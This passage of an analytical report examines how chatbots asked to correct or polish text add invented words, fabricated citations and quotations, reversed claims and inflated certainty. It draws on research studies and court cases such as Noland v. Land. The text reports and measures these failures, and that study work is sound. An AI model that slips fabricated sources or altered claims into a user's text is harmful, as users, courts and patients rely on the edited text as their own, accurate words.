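Many of the invented Irish words had a real stem and a correct ending. For "we sequenced", ChatGPT 4.0 turned *sraith*, meaning "series", into *shraitheamar*, with the correct initial change for the past tense and the correct ending for "we". For "tends", it wrote *tendeann*, the English verb with an Irish ending. Other inventions, such as *chog*, a cut-off form of the verb for "chew", broke the rules of Irish. Four of the larger model's six invented verbs followed those rules.

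These rates are probably much higher than they would be for corrections. Castilho and colleagues chose texts full of technical terms because ordinary news had produced no invented words. They also told the models to try again if they left a word in English. A model that corrects an Irish text can copy most of the user's words and only has to supply its own where it makes a change.

Irish and North Sámi have both many word forms and little text to learn from, so it is hard to tell which is the main problem. In *LMSpell*, Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025) trained small models to correct spelling in nine languages, with at most 5,000 sentences for each in the main test. Google's Gemma 2 reached an F0.5 of 95 out of 100 in Korean and 75 in Turkish, two languages that build long words from many parts. The test texts differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable across languages,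 but they show that good correction is possible in a language with many word forms.

In Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, Gemma 2 scored 4 without special training, 62 after training on about 5,000 sentences and 83 after about 510,000. This suggests that a lack of suitable training is a large part of the problem. However, Gunathilake and colleagues didn't count invented words separately. Their scoring program counts any extra word as an error, whether or not the word exists.

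Results for old Finnish newspapers are similar. When Kanerva and colleagues used six open models to correct text from scanned pages, all six increased the number of wrong characters in Finnish, by between 19% and 77%, while five of the six reduced it in English. None of the six officially supported Finnish. Some of the new errors may have been invented words, but the study doesn't separate these from real words in the wrong place or from missing text.

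### A simple way to count them

A useful measure would be the number of words in the output that are neither in the user's text nor in a dictionary. If O is the set of words in the output, S the set in the user's text and D the dictionary, the suspects are:

O \ (S ∪ D)

In "The county may close two libriaries if costs rise", the words "county", "libriaries" and "rise" are new. "County" and "rise" are in the dictionary, so only "libriaries" might be an invented word.

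Kiulian and colleagues used a similar measure for free writing, the share of a model's words that were missing from a list of 2.6 million Ukrainian or 3.9 million Arabic words. For corrections, it makes sense to exclude words from the user's text as well, so that names, coinages and copied errors aren't counted as the model's inventions.

A dictionary is still necessary to identify invented words because most new words in a correction are real. *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences* (2024) sorted the words that models had added when they cleaned up transcripts of spoken Polish. These included corrected verb forms, words the speaker had left out and doubtful changes, such as a masculine verb for a woman. The doubtful changes matter, but a dictionary check will miss them because the words exist.

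The measure also flags some correct words. If a user types "Marhte" and the model correctly returns "Marthe", the name may be in neither the dictionary nor the original. New compounds cause the same problem, especially in languages such as Finnish, where writers can form them freely.

Pirinen, in *Can advances in NLP lead to worse results for Uralic languages*, shows how much depends on the dictionary. In May 2025, Pirinen ran three spellcheckers over a Finnish translation of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has 18,861 words. By Pirinen's count, 63 of them were non-words, mostly dialect, old spellings and playful forms. Google Docs found 41 of these but also flagged 565 correct words, including *kyynellammikko*, "lake of tears". Omorfi, a program that combines a dictionary with rules for building words, found 43 and flagged only 59 correct ones. (ChatGPT found four, but it began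 to repeat itself after about 70 words, so its result isn't comparable.)

Google Docs raises about 30 false alarms per 1,000 words and Omorfi about three. If one word in ten is new after a correction, and the new words are no harder for the checker than the rest, checking only the new words would raise about three false alarms per 1,000 words of text with Google's checker and 0.3 with Omorfi. The text could easily contain fewer than three invented words per 1,000, so someone who knows the language would have to check each flagged word.

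A program with rules for building words may accept an invented word that follows those rules, such as *shraitheamar*. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) warns of a similar problem in Wolof, where a wrongly formed suffix can produce a string that passes a dictionary check.

A bigger word list doesn't solve this either. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for the wrong regular forms of 92 irregular English verbs, such as "teached", and found all of them. A list made from that text would accept "teached", while a smaller, stricter list would flag more of the user's legitimate compounds.

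## Added content: facts, phrases and citations the user never wrote

A correction can also add real words, and with them facts, opinions or sources that have no basis in the user's text. Many corrections have to insert a word, such as the "a" missing from a learner's "She is teacher", and those insertions don't count as added content. These constructed examples show the difference.

| Typed | Returned | Does the grammar need another word? | Does the user's text show which one? |
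|---|---|---|---|
| The county may close library on Mill Road. | The county may close **the** library on Mill Road. | Yes | Yes |
| Sorry, I can come tonight because I'm ill. | Sorry, I **can't** come tonight because I'm ill. | No | Yes |
| The county may the library in June. | The county may **close** the library in June. | Yes | No |
| The county may close the library. | The county may close the **much-loved** library. | No | No |

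An insertion is fine when the user's text shows what is missing, even if the sentence is grammatical without it. In "Sorry, I can come tonight, I'm ill", the words "sorry" and "ill" make it nearly certain that the writer meant "can't". If a user writes "The county will the library next year" and the model returns "The county will close the much-loved library next year", both "close" and "much-loved" are added content. The model had more reason to add "close", since the sentence has no main verb. But the county might also sell, repair or reopen the library, and a model that picks one of these makes the claim on the user's behalf. If the previous sentence had been about library closures, "close" would be a needed insertion.

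### Sentences with a piece missing

The learner's fragment about a late film, "it immediately", has the same kind of gap. In 2023, Coyne and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a plain correction request, and both models added a verb, though the human editor had left the fragment unchanged.

Raters gave 1.33 out of 10 to the untouched fragment, 4 to GPT-4's "will be shown immediately", and 9.66 to GPT-3.5's "will be cancelled immediately". They couldn't know what the writer meant, so the 9.66 shows only that cancelling a film is sensible when it doesn't arrive. Coyne and colleagues suggest that a program could instead highlight the sentence or comment that a verb is missing.

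A correction can also add a reason. Another learner wrote, with no full stop, that if 8 to 9 am is the busiest time, workers would argue "that they drive a bit later". The instruction this time was "Correct this to standard English". The corrected sentence ended "when the traffic is lighter", which gives the workers a reason the learner hadn't stated. The output also had a stray line above the corrected sentence, "when the traffic is more light."

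Coyne and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When a text lacked final punctuation, the model sometimes wrote the missing full stop before the corrected sentence. A language model continues text, so an unfinished sentence can lead it to complete the user's text before correcting it.

Something very similar happened two years later in a commercial product, Intercom's customer-service software. *Issue related to "Fix grammar & spelling" feature* (Vishal, 2025) describes a button that changed "I can assist you in this" to "I can assist you in this matter." and also put the word "matter" on a line above. An Intercom engineer replied that this seemed like a bug.

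Vishal had expected the program to complete the sentence and was complaining only about the stray word it also added. His expectation is understandable, since "matter" adds almost nothing. But if a support agent pressed the same button after typing "We can refund you within", any completion would promise the customer a number of days that the agent never chose.

Better instructions solved only part of the problem in the 2023 tests. The final instruction, which included two worked examples, produced few or no stray lines, which anyone would notice. But it also produced the two endings for the film sentence, which are harder to spot because they look like ordinary corrections.

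### A citation and a book review

A citation can also leave gaps for a chatbot to fill, because its format requires an author and a title. In 2025, Anthropic data scientist Olivia Chen submitted expert testimony in the company's defense against a copyright lawsuit by music publishers. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, found an article that supported her testimony. According to Fortune (2025), Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at the firm, then asked Claude for "a properly formatted legal citation" to the article.

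The citation appears in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), a post about the case on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. It listed Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel as authors and gave the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". Dukanovic told the court that the journal, year and link were correct but the title and authors were wrong. She also said that Claude had introduced wording errors into other citations while formatting them.

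Dukanovic called this an honest citation mistake. The publishers argued in *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that this description played down false information in sworn testimony. The judge also saw a great difference between missing a citation and submitting one that an AI had made up. Both descriptions are partly true. The citation referred to a real article, but a reader who searched for the title or authors it gave would not have found that article. This is one of the more worrying examples because formatting a reference is about as narrow a task as correcting a sentence.

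Added content doesn't have to be false. In January 2026 the New York Times published the novelist Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. A reader noticed that the review resembled an earlier one in the Guardian. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes some of the overlap. Preston's review added a comma to the Guardian's "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" and changed its "song of love to a country of contradictions" to a "love song" to one.

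Preston said he used an AI tool on a draft he had written and failed to spot the language it "dropped in", according to his explanation reprinted in Kirkus Reviews' *NYT Drops Book Reviewer Who Admits to AI Use*. TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* instead describes the tool as helping to draft the piece. These reports don't include Preston's instruction to the tool, which would show how much it was supposed to change. If his account is right, the tool added another critic's opinions to his review, and he published them as his own.

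### Noland v. Land of the Free

The most detailed public record of such a case is *Noland v. Land*, a California Court of Appeal opinion from 12 September 2025. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the owners of two properties over her pay and treatment at work. The owners asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge turned them down because they hadn't given enough notice, but they asked again and won.

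On appeal, Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, argued that the law didn't allow a second motion for summary judgment. His opening brief quoted a 2011 case, *Schimmel v. Levin*, as stating that the ban on repeated motions applies "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". The quotation would have directly supported Noland's argument, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment, and the California Supreme Court had already ruled that trial judges may reconsider such decisions.

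Of the 23 case quotations in the brief, 21 were fabricated, and the reply brief had many more. Most of the cases were real, though at least one seems not to exist, and the real ones often dealt with something else. For example, the brief cited one for a quotation about "frivolous litigation tactics", but that case was about whether an estate agent should pay a client's legal fees, and it contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics".

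Mostafavi told the judges he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI programs to check for errors. He hadn't read the enhanced versions before filing them. In Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*, he says he asked ChatGPT to improve the wording and make it look "more professionally written". According to LAist, he also said he hadn't known ChatGPT would add case citations.

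But in his earlier written answer to the court, he said he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds more like asking for sources than for better prose. He may have done both. Without his original drafts and the conversations with ChatGPT, nobody else can tell how many of the 21 quotations were added during the editing.

The court didn't need to settle this, because its reasoning applies regardless of where a citation came from. It accepted that Mostafavi hadn't known AI tools fabricate sources and hadn't meant to deceive anyone. But a lawyer has to read every case he cites, and anyone who had read these cases would have seen that the quotations weren't there. The court also rejected his argument that the errors were isolated and the legal points were sound anyway. It held that the appeal was frivolous and that the briefs broke a rule requiring lawyers to support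 their points with real authority.

The court refused to accept corrected briefs and ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000. It called this a conservative amount, given his remorse and lack of intent, and noted that penalties for frivolous appeals had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500 in 2013. It awarded the property owners no sanctions, partly because their own lawyers hadn't reported the fake quotations and apparently learned of them only from the court.

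The opinion also quotes another court's observation that AI tools are more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support the user's position. The *Schimmel* quotation fits this well, because Noland's argument contradicted California law and a program could make it look well supported only by making something up.

### Other lawyers who blamed editing tools

In a case decided three weeks later, the lawyer Glenn Ellis first blamed writing assistants for the errors in a brief he had prepared, then changed his account. The brief cited nine cases. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group* (2025), four of the citations misstated the law, four came with fabricated quotations, and one had a fabricated quotation from a case that didn't exist.

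According to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025), Ellis at first suspected that the writing checkers Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted the errors. Among other things, he thought quotation marks had appeared around passages he had meant as paraphrases. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes what seems to be one of his filings, which describes using ProWritingAid to edit the brief and, at one point, to replace square brackets with parentheses.

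Ellis later said that an AI legal research tool had found the cases, and that either he or the tool had wrongly marked the passages as quotations. The judge found that Ellis had relied exclusively on the tool to find his authorities, and ordered him to pay some of the other side's costs. A writing assistant could still have added a quotation mark somewhere, but the finding makes the original explanation much weaker.

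The idea is at least plausible, and it shows how small an addition can be. Putting quotation marks around a lawyer's summary of a case changes none of the words but attributes them to a judge.

404 Media also quotes lawyers in Michigan who used AI for research and for checking spelling, syntax and grammar. They said an internet failure on a deadline night in April disrupted their checks, so they missed incorrect text that AI had put in parentheses after five case citations. They didn't say whether the incorrect text came from the research or the proofreading.

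These explanations all come from lawyers in trouble, and letting a grammar checker alter a brief sounds more forgivable than failing to check one's research. Most of the 18 explanations that 404 Media collected mention assistants, research tools, illness and deadlines rather than editing. The cases therefore don't show how often editing tools add citations, and only *Noland* provides fairly strong evidence that one did so at all.

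### Why authors miss additions to their own text

Unlike people who ask a chatbot to write something from scratch, people who get their own text back have good reason to think they've already seen the content. They wrote the argument and checked the facts, so only the language seems to need checking. Mostafavi told the Daily Journal that he had "looked at the format, not the content".

His case is a poor test of this explanation, though, because he hadn't read the enhanced briefs. The citation in Chen's testimony is better evidence. Dukanovic said her team had checked the citations by hand and still missed the wrong title and authors. Since the link led to the right article, someone who only confirmed that it worked would have found nothing wrong.

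Additions are also hard to spot because they fit the surrounding text. The *Schimmel* quotation supported the point Mostafavi was making, and the borrowed phrases in Preston's review described the same book's characters. False citations also follow the standard form, with a case name, a court and a year, so they look like real ones.

Other readers may miss the errors too. A colleague of Ellis's reviewed the brief before filing it and told the court that she had no reason to suspect the citations. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers also seem not to have noticed, though they had every reason to look for weaknesses.

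Running the text through more AI programs didn't help Mostafavi. Mixon, the managing attorney of the court district that decided the case, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the programs amplified one another's fabrications, but the opinion itself shows only that the checks failed.

All of this evidence comes from people who were caught, and they had reasons to describe their mistakes as natural. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could return people's essays to them with the spelling fixed and one sentence added, and count how many people noticed the addition.

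### Enhancing and correcting

Mostafavi asked for enhancement, a much broader request than correction. A model that tries to make a legal brief look more professional may add citations, because professional briefs contain many. A request to improve a text doesn't permit made-up sources, but it leads a model to rewrite whole paragraphs, where it can invent a source. A model that only fixes spelling copies nearly everything, so it has far fewer chances to add one.

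Users may not see much difference between asking AI to fix their grammar and asking it to improve their writing. After *Noland*, the California Courts of Appeal posted advice for people who want to use AI in a court case. SoCal Appellate's *Appellate AI Guidance* (2025) reproduces its list of things AI may be able to help with, which includes "Fix grammar and improve your writing". The advice warns that AI makes mistakes, especially about the law, but someone who follows it could easily make both requests at once and expect only the wording to change.

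*Noland* is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots respond when asked only to fix typos. The film sentence and the formatted citation are closer to that situation, and in both the model filled a gap. So a chatbot asked only for corrections seems most likely to add content where the user's text has a gap. Suppose a student's draft says "as Jones argues (2019, p. )", with the page number left blank to look up later. If a model fills in "p. 47", the student loses the reminder to check.

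## Changed meaning: altered claims, stance and certainty

A correction can change what a text says without adding any facts or sources. It can turn a possibility into a certainty, swap the two sides of a comparison or make the writer's judgment less clear. These changes are easy to miss because they often involve only a word or two. Researchers also disagree about how to measure them.

### What counts as the same meaning

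Two versions of a text have the same meaning if they make the same claims, reach the same conclusion and express the same degree of certainty. The claims are what the text says about the world, leaving aside how sure the writer is. The conclusion is the view the text argues for. Here is a constructed sentence, followed by four possible edits:

*The new bus lane may cut delays but will remove 20 parking spaces, so the council shouldn't build it.*

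| Edit | Same claims? | Same conclusion? | Same certainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| may **reduce** delays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| will remove **up to** 20 parking spaces | No | Yes | Yes |
| **will** cut delays | Yes | Yes | No |
| so the council **should weigh its options** | Yes | No | Yes |

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test for whether a claim's meaning has changed. Annotators imagined checking the original and rewritten claims against evidence, and counted the meaning as changed if any possible evidence would support one but not the other. A plan that removes 12 parking spaces fits "up to 20" but not "20", so replacing one phrase with the other fails the test. An edit that calls a method "fantastic" passes, because no table or chart could show that it wasn't.

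This test doesn't fully cover certainty. Under the same guidelines, "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" count as having the same meaning, although most readers would trust the second less.

People also disagree when they apply such a rule. Four researchers judged 282 claims that a model had reworded, and in 82% of their judgments the meaning was the same. The strictest researcher saw a change in 33% of cases and the most lenient in 5%, so any figure for how often a model changes meaning depends partly on who is judging.

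To judge whether a correction changed the meaning, researchers should ideally compare the corrected text with what the writer meant to say, but most have only the draft. The draft is a good enough substitute for long, fluent essays, where most sentences say what the writer intended.

### Eighty-six essays about self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) compared how people and models revise the same essays. The essays came from an existing collection written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In them, 86 university students argued for or against self-driving cars as if for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it.

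Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. (Their charts name Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their sample essays name Claude Haiku 4.5.) They made five kinds of request:

- a general revision
- a "minimal" edit
- a revision for grammar
- finishing the essay from its first paragraph
- expanding the ideas in more depth

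To compare drafts with revisions, they used a language model to turn each essay into an embedding, a long list of numbers. These numbers place the essay at a point in space, usually near texts with similar content, so each revision can be treated as a move from one point to another.

The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved the essays farther and mostly in a similar direction, into an area where none of the students' essays had been. The models moved essays farthest when asked to finish or expand them, but Abdulhai and colleagues also found the shifts concerning when the models were asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

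The models also replaced far more words than the students did. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when both versions use the same words in the same proportions. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For the minimal request, each model averaged 0.57 or higher.

In a general revision, the models also cut the share of pronouns in the essays by 40% to 60% and raised the share of adjectives by 57% to 90%. With the minimal request, the share of pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and that of adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

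Removing pronouns such as "I" can change how certain a text sounds, as well as its style. One student wrote "I believe this would be an accommodation" about cars for people with disabilities. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit begins the sentence with "This accommodation would make", which turns the opinion into a plain statement.

### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

The paper's most striking example is the end of an essay that Claude Haiku revised for grammar. The student had argued that America may not be ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude's version, America is not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

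The student's reason was that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, but Claude changed it to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Both can be true only if the two weigh exactly the same.

The conclusion didn't change, so the argument no longer works. If the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, that is a reason to think America might be ready for self-driving cars. The essay still opposes them, so a reader who checked only its position could easily miss that its main reason now supports the other side.

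The edit made three more changes to the same two sentences:

- The student wrote "perhaps America is not ready". Claude dropped "perhaps", which makes the conclusion more certain.
- Claude added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", a condition the student hadn't set.
- The student wrote that a slow transition would cause "lingering tension". In Claude's version, the tension lasts until production costs come down, which is a new claim about what would end it.

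The student's two sentences had no grammatical errors to fix. The model may have swapped the informal words "perks" and "cons" for more formal ones and put the replacements in the wrong places, but that is a guess.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, even when editing for grammar. They give examples but don't count how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different conclusion, so their evidence shows that a model can reverse a claim during a grammar edit, but not how often this happens.

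### Did the expert's comments invite the changes?

The wording of the requests weakens the case against the models. The paper describes the minimal request as one for "only necessary corrections", but it told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that replaced most of the sentences was following that instruction, so the results for minimal edits show how models rewrite text and are weak evidence of how they correct it.

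The grammar instruction, "Revise this essay for grammar," was closer to a real correction request. It didn't include a request to leave everything else alone, but most users wouldn't include one either.

The bigger problem is that the expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given both the comments and a request to fix the grammar had two conflicting tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the requests without the comments, and the difference is large. The table shows the size of the shift for two of the models. The two embedding programs have different scales, so only rows with the same program are comparable.

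| Request | Embedding program | Expert's comments included? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | Google's | No | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Revise for grammar | Google's | Yes | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Revise for grammar | MiniLM | No | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | MiniLM | No | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | MiniLM | Yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |

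Adding the comments roughly tripled how far a grammar request shifted the essays. Without them, the grammar request shifted the essays only about a fifth as far as the rewriting request for GPT-5 mini, and about a ninth as far for Gemini. People who ask a chatbot to fix an essay's grammar don't usually attach a page of comments on the argument, so the results without comments are the better guide to ordinary corrections.

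The sample essays show the same pattern. One student warned that hackers would target self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added that hackers could cause collisions or disable safety features, and the student's own revision also added a passage about what a hacker could do. In another essay, the grammar edit added a list of public worries, from software failures to lost jobs, and the student added a paragraph about opposition to the technology. The expert had probably asked the students for both of their additions.

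The comments don't explain every change, though. The student who warned about hackers concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini wrote that they were "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term" and recommended further cautious testing. That turns a rejection into something closer to a call for delay. The student's revision kept the original conclusion word for word, so either the expert didn't ask for a softer one or the student ignored the advice.

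The students' revisions are also an odd standard for sameness of meaning, because the students were supposed to improve their arguments and were free to change their stance, which a model asked to correct a text is not. One student, whose essay began with a friend's car accident, had weighed both sides of self-driving cars and ended up wary of them. In revision, this student added a paragraph giving three reasons against making the cars popular. That changed the essay's stance more than GPT-5 mini did when editing the same essay for grammar.

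### The trial with 100 writers

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

Of those 55, 28 used the chatbot lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of the text. GPT-4o judged which side each essay took. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 essays without AI had been neutral, about 34 in 100 would have been neutral with heavy use.

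This result is about letting a model write an essay, not having it correct one. The experiment randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, and their essays might have been more neutral even without it.

### Why similarity scores don't settle the question

A text's embedding depends on its topic, wording, formality and length as well as its claims. When three models move the embeddings of 86 essays in the same direction, they may be giving all the essays the same opinion or the same formal style. Abdulhai and colleagues favor the first explanation and describe the direction as support for self-driving cars. But all five of GPT-5 mini's versions of the essay about hackers still argued that the risks outweigh the benefits, which fits a shared style better.

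The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lower when they don't. A long essay gets one list for all its sentences, so reversing a claim in one sentence has little effect on the score.

A simpler measure shows the problem. It scores these constructed sentences by how much the words they use differ, from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common).

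| Compared with "The perks do not outweigh the cons" | Same meaning? | Difference in words |
|---|---|---|
| The cons do not outweigh the perks | No | 0 |
| The disadvantages are at least as great as the advantages | Yes | 0.76 |

The score is perfect for the sentence that reverses the claim and bad for the one that keeps it. Embeddings do better because they account for word order, but they have a milder form of the same weakness.

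Researchers can therefore interpret similar numbers in opposite ways. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between personal stories and their rewritten versions, and took this as confirmation that the models had changed mainly the style. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same MiniLM program but took the distance between drafts and revisions as a sign of changed meaning. These scores can't establish whether a particular claim survived, because a rewrite that dropped a crucial "not" could still score higher than one that kept every event intact.

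There is direct evidence of this from medicine. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had models rewrite and summarize clinical notes, and scored the results with BERTScore, a common measure that compares the embeddings of individual words. The average scores ranged from 82% to 86%. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to keep the original hedges in its summaries, the share of findings with the right degree of certainty rose from 43% to 63%. The BERTScore rose from 83.5% to just 85.9%. Someone who looked only at that score would have seen a small improvement. (General similarity scores also matched real damage poorly in DELEGATE-52, a test of repeated document editing.)

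To find a reversed claim, someone has to list the claims in the original and check each one in the output. That takes much longer than computing an embedding, which is probably why few studies do it.

### Lost uncertainty in medical notes

Du and colleagues checked individual statements, but only for certainty. Doctors often write "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism", and the difference between a possible and a definite diagnosis can determine whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment.

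The researchers collected 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 places where a phrase such as "no evidence of", "likely" or "unclear" applied to a medical finding, and sorted them into five levels:

- certainly absent
- probably present
- possibly present
- impossible to determine yet
- mentioned only as something to check

Three models then had to rewrite the notes in plain language for patients, without changing the meaning, and separately summarize them for the next doctor. The table shows what happened to the findings that the models still mentioned.

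| Model and task | Kept the same level | Became a flat statement | Kept the same level when told to preserve hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rewriting | 34% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewriting | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b, rewriting | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 38% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 38% | 56% |

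Nearly all the errors made findings sound more certain. The models removed the hedge entirely from about two in five findings, and made only 1% to 2% more uncertain than the doctor had.

When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single findings and asked how certain the doctor was, it chose the right level of certainty 78% of the time. It did best on findings that were certainly absent and worst on those that were possibly present. So a model can usually identify "possible pneumonia" as tentative and still change it to "pneumonia" when putting the finding into plain language.

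These figures probably overstate the problem for hedged diagnoses. About a third of the phrases were plain negations, such as "no pneumonia", which aren't uncertain. The list of hedges came from clinical writing, and a version for patients may express the same doubt in other phrases, such as "we can't be sure". If the program missed those, it counted preserved hedges as lost. Two reviewers also found that the program identified the finding and its hedge correctly in only 82% of the cases they checked.

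Both tasks required the models to write new sentences, whereas a model that only fixes spelling can copy "possible" from the original. The study shows which way certainty tends to move when a model rewrites a sentence, but its percentages don't measure how often that happens when someone asks a model to fix a typo.

### More certain than the original

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked at rewriting on a smaller scale, where models had less reason to change anything. They took 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and asked five models to paraphrase them. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change is:

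δ = c(output) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the output sounds more certain. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two versions, unlabelled, instead of measuring c for each text. They also asked 129 people, who often disagreed with one another, to judge 240 of the pairs. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements matched the people's average better than a typical individual's did.

Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology reports. In one example, a report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

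Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty scientific findings, because a set of mostly tentative sentences has more room to become more certain than less certain. Four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the tentative findings more certain, but only 20% to 50% of the confident ones less certain.

Larger models still changed how certain the findings sounded. When the task was to rewrite findings as news, the rate was 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version, at 46% against 44%. By the same measure, 24% of news sentences that journalists had written about these findings differed in certainty from the original. The journalists had more context and different aims, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that the models weren't just copying the habits of science reporters.

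Some clinics use software that drafts notes from the audio of consultations. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts from two companies' software with the notes that clinicians approved. In the passages they changed, clinicians added hedges more often than they removed them. One possible explanation is that the drafts sounded too certain, although clinicians may also hedge to protect themselves.

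A user who asks for a correction has little reason to expect either kind of change. But the same tendency could affect a correction whenever the model rewords a sentence, as when Claude dropped "perhaps" from the student's essay.

### Grammar fixes and a fact-checker's verdict

Wu and colleagues used prompts much closer to a correction request. They started with claims from scientific papers, each paired with a table or chart that supported it and an altered version that refuted it. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b reword the claims using several kinds of request, including plain ones such as "Fix any grammar mistakes in the following text." Every request also told it not to alter the facts. Eleven other models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, judged whether the evidence supported each claim before and after the rewording.

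Each model judged every claim ten times, and the share of "supported" verdicts served as its confidence. If the grammar fixes had often changed the claims' meaning, the models should have made more mistakes on the corrected claims, because the evidence would no longer have matched them.

The grammar fixes made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. Average confidence changed by at most 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some of the best evidence that chatbots usually preserve a claim when asked to correct the text and leave the facts alone.

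But an average can hide changes that cancel out. After the grammar fixes, the models' majority verdicts flipped on 3% to 12% of claims. Some of those flips could reflect real changes in meaning, but many are probably noise, because the models' answers varied from one run to the next and adding a single decorative word such as "notable" caused about as many flips. The researchers didn't include the grammar fixes in their human check of meaning, so it can't be used to distinguish real changes from noise.

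Requests for a more cautious tone had a clearer effect. They raised every model's confidence in claims that the evidence refuted, by 0.02 to 0.09 on average. That makes sense, because "roughly 30%" is harder to refute than "30%". In one case, the rewrite changed a claim that results "indicated" more kinds of bacteria in clinical samples to say that they "suggested" this. One model rejected the original in all ten runs but accepted the new version in nine. The rewrite also changed other words in the sentence, so the softer verb may not have been the only cause.

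## Changed tone and lost personal voice

A correction can keep every claim in a text and still change what the text tells the reader about its writer. Suppose someone types this reply to an invitation:

*cant make it tonight, so sorry!! have fun*

A good correction is "Can't make it tonight, so sorry!! Have fun." A model might instead return "I am unable to attend tonight. I apologise, and I hope you enjoy yourselves." Both versions mean the same thing, but the second sounds cold, and a friend who receives it may wonder what they did wrong.

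Tone is the attitude a message conveys, such as warmth, anger or sarcasm. Voice is the set of habits that makes a person's writing recognisable, such as favourite phrases or frequent exclamation marks. Most changes to tone or voice are also over-corrections, because contractions, slang and double exclamation marks aren't errors in a message to a friend.

### Three hundred personal stories

In March 2026 van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person stories about people's own lives. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking. Each model rewrote each story three times, with three different requests:

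- improve the story while preserving its meaning
- improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone
- rewrite it

None of these is a correction request, so the results show what models do to a story when they are free to reword it.

Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style in stories before and after three models rewrote them. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. A plain request to rewrite the stories had almost the same effect. The table shows six of the features, averaged over the models.

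| Feature | Change after a request to improve |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
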